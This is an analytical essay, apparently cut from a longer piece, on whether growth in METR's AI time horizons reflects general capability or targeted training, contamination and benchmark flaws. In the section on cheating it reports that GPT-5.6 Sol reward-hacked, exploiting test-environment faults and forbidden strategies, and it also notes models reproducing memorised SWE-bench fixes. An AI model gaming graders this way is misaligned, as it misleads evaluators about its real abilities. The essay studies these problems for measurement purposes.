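They are much weaker evidence that judgment is improving slowly. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. This is consistent with the absence of useful designs if a design can pass the bar without being useful to METR. Over roughly the same year, the longest horizons on METR's suites rose from about five hours to about a week. The grades have no fixed distance between them, so nobody can say whether the improvement in grade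 is more or less progress than the increase in horizons.

A count of useful designs can also make steady improvement look like stagnation followed by a sudden jump. Suppose the quality of a model's designs follows a normal distribution, and METR's staff would call a design useful only if it were at least three standard deviations above the model's average. About one design in 740 would qualify. If the next model's average were one standard deviation higher, about one in 44 would qualify, and after another equal step, about one in six. With 20 designs from each model, METR would probably find no useful designs from the first, none or one from the second, and about three from the third.

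The count would be more informative with a human comparison. If METR's staff also rejected most designs by experienced researchers, we could conclude little about the models from a score of zero. Newsroom America reports such a comparison for the philosophy task but not for designing evaluations.

Graders also disagree, and their errors can make progress on hard-to-score work look slower than equal progress on checkable work. If graders wrongly reverse one verdict in five, a true rise in the success rate from 20% to 80% will appear as a rise from 32% to 68%. A 50% horizon would be less affected, because with random errors of this kind a true success rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%.

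The level of performance still matters to anyone using these systems. If a program can check the result, a system that succeeds half the time can try again until it passes. Five independent attempts would give it a 97% chance of at least one success. The real gain is smaller, because repeated attempts by the same model tend to have the same outcome. Without a reliable check, someone has to find the good answer. Kwa says some tasks that are critical and hard to verify would need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating.

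Graders could measure the rate of improvement by comparing pairs of designs, one from an older model and one from a newer model, without knowing which is which. In the example above, they would prefer the newer model's design about 76% of the time after each step, even while neither model produced anything useful. These comparisons would still depend on the graders' taste, and expert time is expensive. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

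## What developers train on, and how it shows in the scores

Progress on hard-to-score work may stay difficult to measure for years, but we can look for targeted training more directly by checking what developers train their models on and whether scores rise where that training would raise them. Developers publish little about their training data, so most of the evidence comes from companies that sell them training tasks and from patterns in test results.

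### Raising the horizon without trying to

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer can raise its models' time horizon by training for what it already cares about. An appendix to the HCAST paper describes each task, in order of length. The leading models of 2025 had horizons close to 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and most of the tasks listed at that length are security contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could write or buy practice tasks of both kinds and mix them into the last stage of training. METR's suite has so few tasks of this length that passing one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

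In the post, shash42 doesn't accuse developers of doing this to look good on METR's chart. They probably have other reasons, and shash42 notes that OpenAI has explicitly said it targets these skills in its Codex coding models. A developer that had never looked at METR's suite could therefore still raise its models' scores on it, and their time horizons would grow faster than their ability at work they aren't trained for.

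The published tasks test ordinary skills. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models' horizons when they answer without reasoning first, uses the public part of HCAST, 11 of the benchmark's 78 task families. The tasks include building a basic web server, answering questions about a set of research papers, and making small changes to images so that a classifier mislabels them. A company that sells training data could easily produce hundreds of similar tasks, even if it knew nothing about METR.

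Developers may not train equally on everything in the suite. If shash42 is right that Anthropic avoided training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on security contests, the choice of topics lowered that model's horizon. A commenter offered an even bet on a different explanation for HCAST's odd results, that people solving longer tasks take mental steps that don't appear in the training data they produce. Neither had evidence about what Anthropic trained on.

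### What developers buy

Companies that build training tasks sell them as part of reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and a grader that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Mathematics and coding environments came first and remain the most plentiful. In a typical coding task, the model has to fix a bug so that a repository's tests pass, as in SWE-bench Verified.

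Developers spend heavily on these tasks. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Even at $20,000 each, a rare price for especially complex software tasks, it would buy 50,000, compared with the 228 in METR's suite.

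According to Dataconomy (2025), Mechanize, a startup that builds a small number of detailed coding environments, offers engineers up to $500,000 a year and is reportedly working with Anthropic. Surge, a data-labelling company with $1.2 billion in annual revenue, has set up a new unit to build environments because its clients want more of them. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company in the same business, is valued at $750 million.

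The evidence is therefore strong that developers train on coding tasks, but weaker that they train on security contests, which Barber and Denain don't mention among the main kinds of training environment. Developers build many environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, so outsiders can't compare the training tasks with METR's.

Even without comparing them directly, we would expect METR's test tasks to overlap with what developers train on. Kwa, writing for METR, points out that anything a program can grade can become a training environment. So the overlap doesn't depend on METR choosing security and machine learning. If METR replaced every security contest with an accounting task that a program can grade, developers could train on accounting too.

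In some respects, developers' training tasks are already more realistic than METR's. SemiAnalysis describes environments that combine a code editor, a browser and Slack, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change while the model is halfway through a task. None of METR's original tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person.

METR and the developers also look for tasks of similar difficulty. Reinforcement learning compares better and worse attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. METR aims for tasks just beyond current models, so many of its hardest tasks are likely to be about as difficult as those developers will train on a year later.

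### How many of METR's tasks are exposed

Contamination is a narrower problem than targeted training because it occurs only when the model has seen the test's own tasks or answers. Estimates of how much of METR's suite is exposed differ widely.

Witkin reports that 64 HCAST tasks, about 34% of the full benchmark, have public solutions. To see how many of these METR used in its original suite, he matched 35 of the suite's 46 HCAST families to the contamination ratings in the HCAST paper. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. He concludes that about a third of the HCAST tasks have solutions in models' training data and that almost two-thirds carry some risk of contamination.

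METR counts 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (15%) as having public statements and solutions, including 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks (18%). Its estimate differs from Witkin's partly because he counts task families, which contain from one to 20 tasks each, and uses an earlier version of the suite. Their definitions probably differ too. If METR never published a task but the answer appears somewhere on the web, Witkin could count the task as exposed while METR counts it as private.

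Even Witkin's figure is too low for contamination to explain most of the growth. A third of the original suite's 97 HCAST tasks is about 32 tasks, or 19% of the whole suite. If GPT-4 had failed all 32 and Claude Opus 4.5 had passed them all from memory, this would have added about three doublings to the horizon, assuming an evenly spread suite where 6.3 percentage points are worth one doubling. The horizon rose by 5.7 doublings between those two models. The true effect must be much smaller than three doublings, because GPT-4 also learned from public web pages and Claude Opus 4.5 could have solved many of the tasks without having seen them.

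### Removing the public tasks

In its March 2026 analysis, METR tested for contamination by recalculating each model's horizon without the 34 public tasks. If models had memorised those tasks, their horizons should fall.

Removing the public tasks changed most 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a 10% fall equals about three weeks of progress. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse, as would be expected if contamination had raised their scores. But 80% horizons are also more sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

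Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That is a fall of 0.74 doublings (log₂(719/431)), or 97 days of progress if horizons double every 131 days and 66 days if they double every 89. Including the public tasks therefore put the model two to three months further along the trend. When METR also corrected for random errors in the task lengths, the private-only horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes.

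To find the cause, METR compared the model with its predecessor on the public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least once.

| Public task | Part of suite | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model with reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve contest problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale study of scaling laws | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
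| Repair a model's word embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Find the formula behind a set of data (level 2) | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Research question on local files | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

On the four RE-Bench tasks, the average success rate rose from 25% to 97%. These tasks take people about eight hours, and the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 predicts only about 56% success at that length. The model did much better on them than their length suggests, so including them raised its time horizon.

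Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR notes that these are optimisation tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6 also did well on the optimisation tasks in Anthropic's model card. METR therefore suspects that the fall only shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

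This is probably right. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's denial, but a model that had only memorised RE-Bench would have no advantage on other optimisation tasks. Removing the public tasks from the suite can't show whether the model had seen them, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and the suite has no others of this kind. The horizon would fall either way. METR could separate memorisation from skill at optimisation by writing new optimisation tasks, keeping them private, and checking whether Claude Opus 4.6 does as well on them.

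Good results on the new tasks would rule out memorisation but not targeted training. Optimisation tasks suit reinforcement learning particularly well, because a program can measure how much faster or more accurate a solution is. Barber and Denain report that Prime Intellect, which runs a marketplace for environments, has offered bounties for AI research tasks such as nanoGPT speedrunning, which means training a small language model as fast as possible. Practice on such tasks might well improve a model's RE-Bench score even if it had never seen a RE-Bench task.

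The whole private-only test has the same limitation, because practice on security contests would help as much with METR's private contests as with its public ones. The small changes METR found for most models are good evidence against serious contamination from the published tasks, but almost no evidence for or against targeted training.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Exposure can be a much bigger problem for a benchmark with public tasks. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects, so both the problems and the fixes are on the web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested its own GPT-5.2, as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for exposure to this material.

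For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and the official fix and had it question the model being tested for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out details that model could know only from training. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. Where the evidence of exposure was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. All three tested models could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some problems.

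OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model's results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers considered almost impossible because the tests required details missing from the problem statements. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes for the relevant software. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A gain of that size could come entirely from such problems, though this doesn't prove that exposure caused the rise.

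Faulty tests also limited the scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

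The audit proves that models had been exposed to the benchmark's problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figure. The rapid growth of horizons on SWE-bench Verified is still weaker evidence for METR's trend, because the SWE-bench trend would be too steep if newer models had seen more of the fixes or more discussion of them. METR's suite is less vulnerable because most of its tasks are private.

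### Did reinforcement learning cause the faster growth?

Horizons have grown faster since 2024, about when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, suggests that scaling up this training may have caused the faster growth. By the post's figures, two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months.

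The dates fit only roughly, because on the available evidence growth sped up before the first model known to come from the wave of reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain trace that wave to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers and came out in a preview version in September 2024. The bend that Moss's models fitted poorly came just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, and Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities also began rising faster early that year. Developers may have been using similar training before they announced it. With so few models, the date of the bend is also uncertain by some months.

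Even if the timing matched perfectly, we could not tell which explanation was right. If reinforcement learning teaches models to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes, it will raise both general capability and METR's horizons. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that models trained on many kinds of checkable task spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. *METR Time Horizons* cites the acceleration in Epoch AI's index as a sign that METR's result is not limited to METR's tasks. But Epoch AI's evidence of an acceleration also comes mostly from programming and mathematics, the fields developers trained on first.

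Differences between models are more informative. According to the forum user tdko, METR gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. This surprised tdko, who thought the model was otherwise very good, though it had never done especially well on SWE-bench. o3's horizon is 1.2 doublings longer, equivalent to more than six months of progress, although the two models were released within a few months of each other. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as capable as o3 in other respects, METR's horizon depends heavily on training for this kind of coding. But one user's impression is weak evidence that it was.

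Barber and Denain's interviews also suggest that training in some fields transfers better than training in others. The founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, while a researcher wanted tasks that share skills. If developers choose tasks partly for how well they transfer, some of the gains on METR's suite should extend to other work.

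If reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost, growth in time horizons should later slow. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought that 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier slope after o3. Another commenter pointed out that 50% horizons showed no such clear slowdown, and preferred to wait for results from newer models. As long as developers keep spending more on training tasks, continued growth would be consistent with both targeted training and general capability.

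A change in what developers buy could provide a better test. Barber and Denain report fast-growing demand for environments based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, often by clicking through a simulated screen. In 2025, horizons on computer use were far shorter than those on software tasks. If targeted training drives the growth in horizons, those on computer use should grow faster once developers buy these environments in large numbers, while horizons on work that nobody trains for should not. If both speed up together, general capability becomes the better explanation.

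### Could an open-weight developer leap ahead?

In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 predicted that the Chinese developers of Kimi and DeepSeek could jump ahead of their rivals on METR's chart just by collecting many machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and training on them. Both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so METR could check this prediction.

METR has published few horizons for open-weight models. Its record of updates lists DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen models in June, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, with no others up to May 2026. The forum user louismegatron notes that the TH1.1 data includes no Chinese model. To test an open-weight model on its private tasks, METR needs a company that runs the model reliably and keeps none of the data.

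The last of these results shows no leap. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* reports that Kimi K2 had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. This put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. GPT-5 already had a horizon of 138 minutes on the same suite.

Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had trained the model for long tasks. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, quotes the company's claim that the model can use tools reliably for 200 to 300 steps in a row. Artificial Analysis (2025) saw the release as part of a trend of reinforcement learning improving performance on long tasks with tools. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. METR's result is consistent with that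 overall assessment, so the model showed no special advantage on METR's tasks.

The lag on METR's suite may be longer than on other tests. In one example from *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek-R1 passed a threshold 4.3 months after o1-preview, about half of Kimi's lag behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's suite. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ. The post also warns that its method can favour closed models, since benchmarks usually include more of them, which gives them more chances of a lucky high score. Still, if METR's tasks were unusually easy to train for, we would expect open-weight models to lag less on them.

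None of this refutes shash42's prediction. METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking a month before shash42 made the prediction, and nobody outside Moonshot knows whether the company had trained on security contests or machine-learning engineering. Later comparisons used other tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 and found that open models lag behind the American frontier by a growing margin, according to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks, though Moonshot chose and published those benchmarks. A METR measurement of Kimi K3 would show whether the model does as well on tasks its developer didn't choose.

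louismegatron suggests another cheap way to catch up, which is to run a Chinese model twice on each task and count it as a success if either attempt passes. If the model succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, two attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same METR task usually end the same way, so the real gain would be much smaller.

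### When a model passes without doing the task

Training on checkable tasks can also distort scores by teaching models to reward hack, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to a pass, so if the grader has loopholes, a model may learn to look for them in other tests. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

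In June 2026, METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable time horizon because the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold (METR, 2026).

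| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress at METR's doubling times since 2023 and 2024. The effect is so large partly because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A model with a horizon of 270 hours and a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's would have a predicted success rate of about 79% on the longest tasks. Each extra success would then move the horizon nearly five times as far as it would in the middle of an evenly spread suite.

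Each rule also has a problem. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting it as success measures the ability to pass METR's tests by any means, which isn't what the time horizon should measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

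METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR can't attribute the cheating to training alone, because it believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. Whatever the cause, the usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures can distort the trend. Growth will look too slow if newer models cheat more often on tasks they could have done honestly, and too fast if reviewers miss more of the cheating as models get better at it.

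## Tests that separate general capability from targeted training

Developers' spending on training tasks shows that targeted training happens, but not how much of the growth in time horizons it produced. To measure that, researchers have to vary either a model's training or the tasks while holding the other fixed. They have done both on other benchmarks, and statisticians have tried to estimate the effect from existing scores. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review's central question about METR's November update is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

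### Giving old and new models the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, introduced a way to compare models whose developers trained them differently. They studied a form of targeted training they call training on the test task, in which developers use knowledge about a test to choose training data, without using the test's own questions. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to a model's early training, or keep whichever mix of training text raises benchmark scores most. They consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

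They tested 56 base models, which are language models that developers haven't yet turned into assistants. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that take several steps. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. Moving the date by a few months made little difference. To estimate how far newer models led older ones, they fitted

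A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to pretrain it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold c, models do no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises with log C at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computation.

They then fine-tuned every model, old and new, on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. The practice data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K.

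| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before the practice | 7 points | 19 points |
| Newer models' lead after the practice | Small, not statistically significant | Small, not statistically significant |
| Average change in a model's rank | 4.8 places | 7.7 places |
| Largest change in a model's rank | 16 places | 21 places |

Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones, as we would expect if the newer models had already had plenty of it.

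Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning simply erases differences between models, whatever their cause. They took only older models and trained copies of some of them for one pass on the practice data. The copies then outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, this lead disappeared, so the method can remove an advantage known to come from practice. It did not erase the effect of computation, because models with more pretraining still scored higher.

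Another experiment made memorisation an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which compares how probable a model finds the text of each answer. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, a large lead appeared. The lead on MMLU disappeared when they scored it by answer text. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage in knowledge.

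These results are strong evidence that modest practice can produce gains that look like progress. After the adjustment, the measured improvement in performance per unit of computation since November 2023 was only a sixth as large. That fraction can't be applied to time horizons, because the comparison holds computation constant, while much of the progress at the frontier comes from using more computation, which the adjustment doesn't remove. And if practice closes the newer models' lead, that shows only that it can replace whatever advantage they had on this test, and they might still be better at something else.

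To apply the method to time horizons, researchers could take open-weight models from two years, train both on the same METR-style tasks, and measure their horizons before and after. Suppose this training raised scores on METR's suite by 7 to 19 points, as it did on MMLU and GSM8K. If the suite were evenly spread, each doubling of the horizon would add 6.3 points, so the gain would equal 1.1 to 3.0 doublings, or 5 to 13 months of growth at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Nobody has shown an effect this large on agents, but the possibility is worth testing.

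Preparing agents is harder than preparing models for an exam. Reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing from tasks it always fails, so an older model would have to begin with short tasks or worked examples. A stronger model may also learn more from the same training, so its remaining lead would reflect both what it could already do and how fast it learns. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that the data may be expensive or private. At environment companies' prices, 5,000 coding tasks would cost $1 million to $10 million.

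Part of an agent's score depends on familiarity with the scaffold, such as knowing how to run commands, when to stop and how to submit an answer. A much cheaper experiment would be to train old and new models on trivially easy tasks in the same scaffold. If the older model's time horizon rose substantially, some of the measured growth would come from familiarity with the way METR runs its tests.

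### Training on one family and testing on others

A transfer experiment trains a model on one family of checkable tasks and measures how much it improves on others. We can express the result as a ratio:

transfer = (doublings gained outside the family) / (doublings gained inside it)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the training raised horizons equally everywhere, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the gains stayed within the trained family. The experiment also needs a control, such as a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on trivial tasks, so that learning to use the tools doesn't count as transfer.

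The choice of tests matters as much as the training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a suitable range, with some tests close to the training tasks and others further away. The training tasks involve working at a computer's command line, as do the three versions of Terminal-Bench used as tests. The other tests include customer requests to an airline and a shop, competition mathematics, and ciphers. To detect contamination, the researchers compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks.

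A check like this makes a gain on Terminal-Bench harder to dismiss as memorisation, but the gain would still come from targeted training. A gain on ciphers would be better evidence of general capability. Mathematics falls somewhere in between. It lies outside the command-line family, but most models have already been trained heavily on it, so they may have little left to gain.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results also help define what counts as "outside". Practice on multiple-choice questions removed the newer models' lead on MMLU and on the reworded versions of ARC and HellaSwag, so its effect extended across subjects. But the lead existed only in the multiple-choice format. A test's format can therefore matter more than its subject in deciding which family it belongs to. A suite of coding tasks on 20 topics may still reward only one trained skill, such as editing code until the tests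 pass.

These experiments are easier to interpret when they show transfer than when they don't. If training on command-line tasks makes a model much better at ciphers, reinforcement learning can produce general gains. If it doesn't, training on hundreds of task families might still produce them, because varied training is more likely to teach habits that work across tasks. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of training tasks fixed and spreading them over two families, then 10, then 50. If the transfer ratio rises with the number of families, experiments that train on only a few families underestimate how general a leading model's gains are.

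The most informative version of this test would need a developer to exclude one task family from all of a leading model's training, then publish the model's time horizon on that family beside its horizons on the others. This would test the training that produced the trend, on a model of the relevant size.

### New tasks that match the old ones

Researchers can also test an unmodified model on new tasks written after its training ended. An early example is GSM1k, a set of maths problems that people wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems. The leading models did about as well on both sets, so they had not simply memorised GSM8K.

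New tasks of the same kind as the old ones test only for contamination. METR did this more crudely by removing its public tasks. A test for targeted training needs new tasks from a family the developer didn't train on, matched to the old ones in length and difficulty.

Testing models from before the suspected training began can show whether the old and new tasks are about equally hard for a model without the extra practice. If these models pass equal shares of both at each task length, a later model that does much better on the old tasks has probably gained something specific to them. This is a better check than matching the tasks by human time alone, because human time explains only about half of the variation in success among METR's tasks longer than a minute.

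If researchers try many candidate tasks and keep those an older model failed, some of those failures will have been bad luck. The same model would do better on a second attempt, and any later model would appear to have improved. Researchers should therefore select tasks with one set of older models and confirm the match with another.

Smaller differences take more tasks to detect. With a slope β of 0.86, roughly o1's value, doubling a model's horizon raises its success rate by about 15 points on tasks close to that horizon. If each set has n such tasks, and repeated attempts at a task mostly end the same way, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about √(0.5/n). The table shows how many tasks each set needs for a difference to equal two standard errors.

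| True gap between the two horizons | Tasks needed in each set |
|---|---|
| Fourfold (2 doublings) | About 22 |
| Twofold (1 doubling) | About 90 |
| 1.4-fold (half a doubling) | About 360 |

A few dozen well-chosen tasks should therefore be enough to detect a large effect of targeted training, but detecting a small one would take more tasks than METR's whole suite contains.

New tasks also become less useful as tests over time. Once a task family becomes known as a test of AI systems, environment companies can produce similar tasks and developers can train on them. A result from an unfamiliar family therefore applies to the models available at the time, and researchers need another family for the next generation.

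### One ability score for each system

Statistical methods cost much less because they use existing results. The simplest gives each AI system a single ability score and each task a single difficulty score. Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability scores of this kind, known as Rasch abilities, and found that they almost exactly match METR's horizons after rescaling.

The match between time horizon and Rasch ability arises because the curve relating difficulty to human time is nearly straight over METR's suite as a whole, so a different set of tasks might not produce it. The match can't distinguish general capability from targeted training, because both measures come from the same attempts at the same tasks. If practice on security contests raises a model's horizon, it raises the model's Rasch ability too.

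Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a horizon to measure what people take it to measure. One is that a single ability and a single difficulty describe the results well enough. They assume this rather than test it, and it is the condition that targeted training would break. A model with heavy practice in one field would need a higher ability there than elsewhere. Researchers could test for this by adding a term to the formula:

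log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ + δⱼₖ − βθᵢ

Here αⱼ is system j's overall ability, θᵢ is the difficulty of task i, and δⱼₖ is the system's extra ability on tasks of type k. If including δ improves predictions for tasks left out of the fit, overall ability alone isn't enough to explain performance. If δ also grows over time for the types of task developers train on most, targeted training is a likely reason.

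A single measure of ability may not be enough to describe a system. Even after giving each task its own difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for a system's repeated attempts at the same task tending to end the same way, because some systems do better or worse on particular tasks than their ability and the task's difficulty would predict. It is not yet known whether these exceptions follow the developers' training priorities.

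Ability scores are also useful where time horizons mean little. The time humans need for a task poorly predicted AI success in METR's study of video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that giving each task a single difficulty score may still work in such cases, which would let researchers compare systems by ability without converting it into hours.

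### Combining several benchmarks

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, extended this approach beyond METR's suite. They fitted one statistical model to METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, the hacking contests in Cybench, and GDPval, which covers professional work in 44 occupations. Their formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

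In this version, θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty. The extra number aᵢ, called discrimination, measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. On METR's tasks, difficulty rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues used that line to convert abilities into hours and found that the horizon doubled about every six months.

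This agrees well with METR's long-run trend, but it is less independent than it looks, because METR's human times set the scale and METR's tasks are part of the data. Three of the other four benchmarks consist of programming, machine learning and hacking tasks whose results a program can check. Only GDPval contains mostly other work, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the answers.

The formula may also give untrained work too little influence. If the discriminations aᵢ are fixed, a system's estimated ability depends only on their sum over the tasks it passed. A task whose results don't follow the general pattern gets a low aᵢ and hardly counts. If most tasks depend on the same trained skill, that skill becomes the general pattern. Estimating ability from GDPval alone and comparing its growth with growth on the other four would test generality better than the combined trend does.

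Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many more benchmarks into one scale. Nguyen and Fithian trace the index to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) and note that the index uses similar statistics but doesn't convert ability into human time. This makes the score harder to interpret, but lets the index include benchmarks that have no human completion times.

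*METR Time Horizons* reports that the index's growth also sped up, to roughly twice its earlier rate. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, including this index, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, so the same caution about fields that developers target applies to this index.

A more recent index shows the same pattern and the same weakness. METR studied progress at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in development, with great uncertainty. It also cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

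### Does a horizon exceed what other scores predict?

An index can help to identify systems whose horizons are unusually long for their other abilities. Researchers would fit a line across models:

log₂ hⱼ = u + vEⱼ + eⱼ

Here hⱼ is model j's horizon and Eⱼ is its score on an index that excludes METR's tasks and, ideally, other coding tests. The residual eⱼ is how far the actual horizon is above the predicted one, in doublings. A residual of 1 means that the horizon is twice as long as predicted from Eⱼ.

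If targeted training on coding explains the growth, residuals should rise over time and be largest for developers that concentrate on coding. If general capability explains it, residuals should stay near zero. The line should be fitted to earlier models and tested on later ones, because fitting it to all of them would hide part of any drift. A high correlation between horizons and the index is weak evidence, since any two measures that rise every year will correlate.

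In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes an informal comparison of this kind. Claude Mythos Preview made a large jump on METR's chart, with a horizon of about 16 hours, but a graph by Naam shows it not far off trend on the ECI. Marcus concludes that the model is very good at coding compared with its predecessors, but that there is no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence. The comparison is suggestive, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that suite. Even ordinary horizons are uncertain by about one doubling in each direction, so one model's residual has to be large to be informative.

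Forecasters also use the relationship to predict horizons from ECI scores. Naam objects that these predictions greatly overestimate the length of task that AI systems can complete in real research. If Naam is right, a model with a residual of zero could still do much worse on real work than we would expect from its horizon or ECI score, because both would overstate its ability in the same way.

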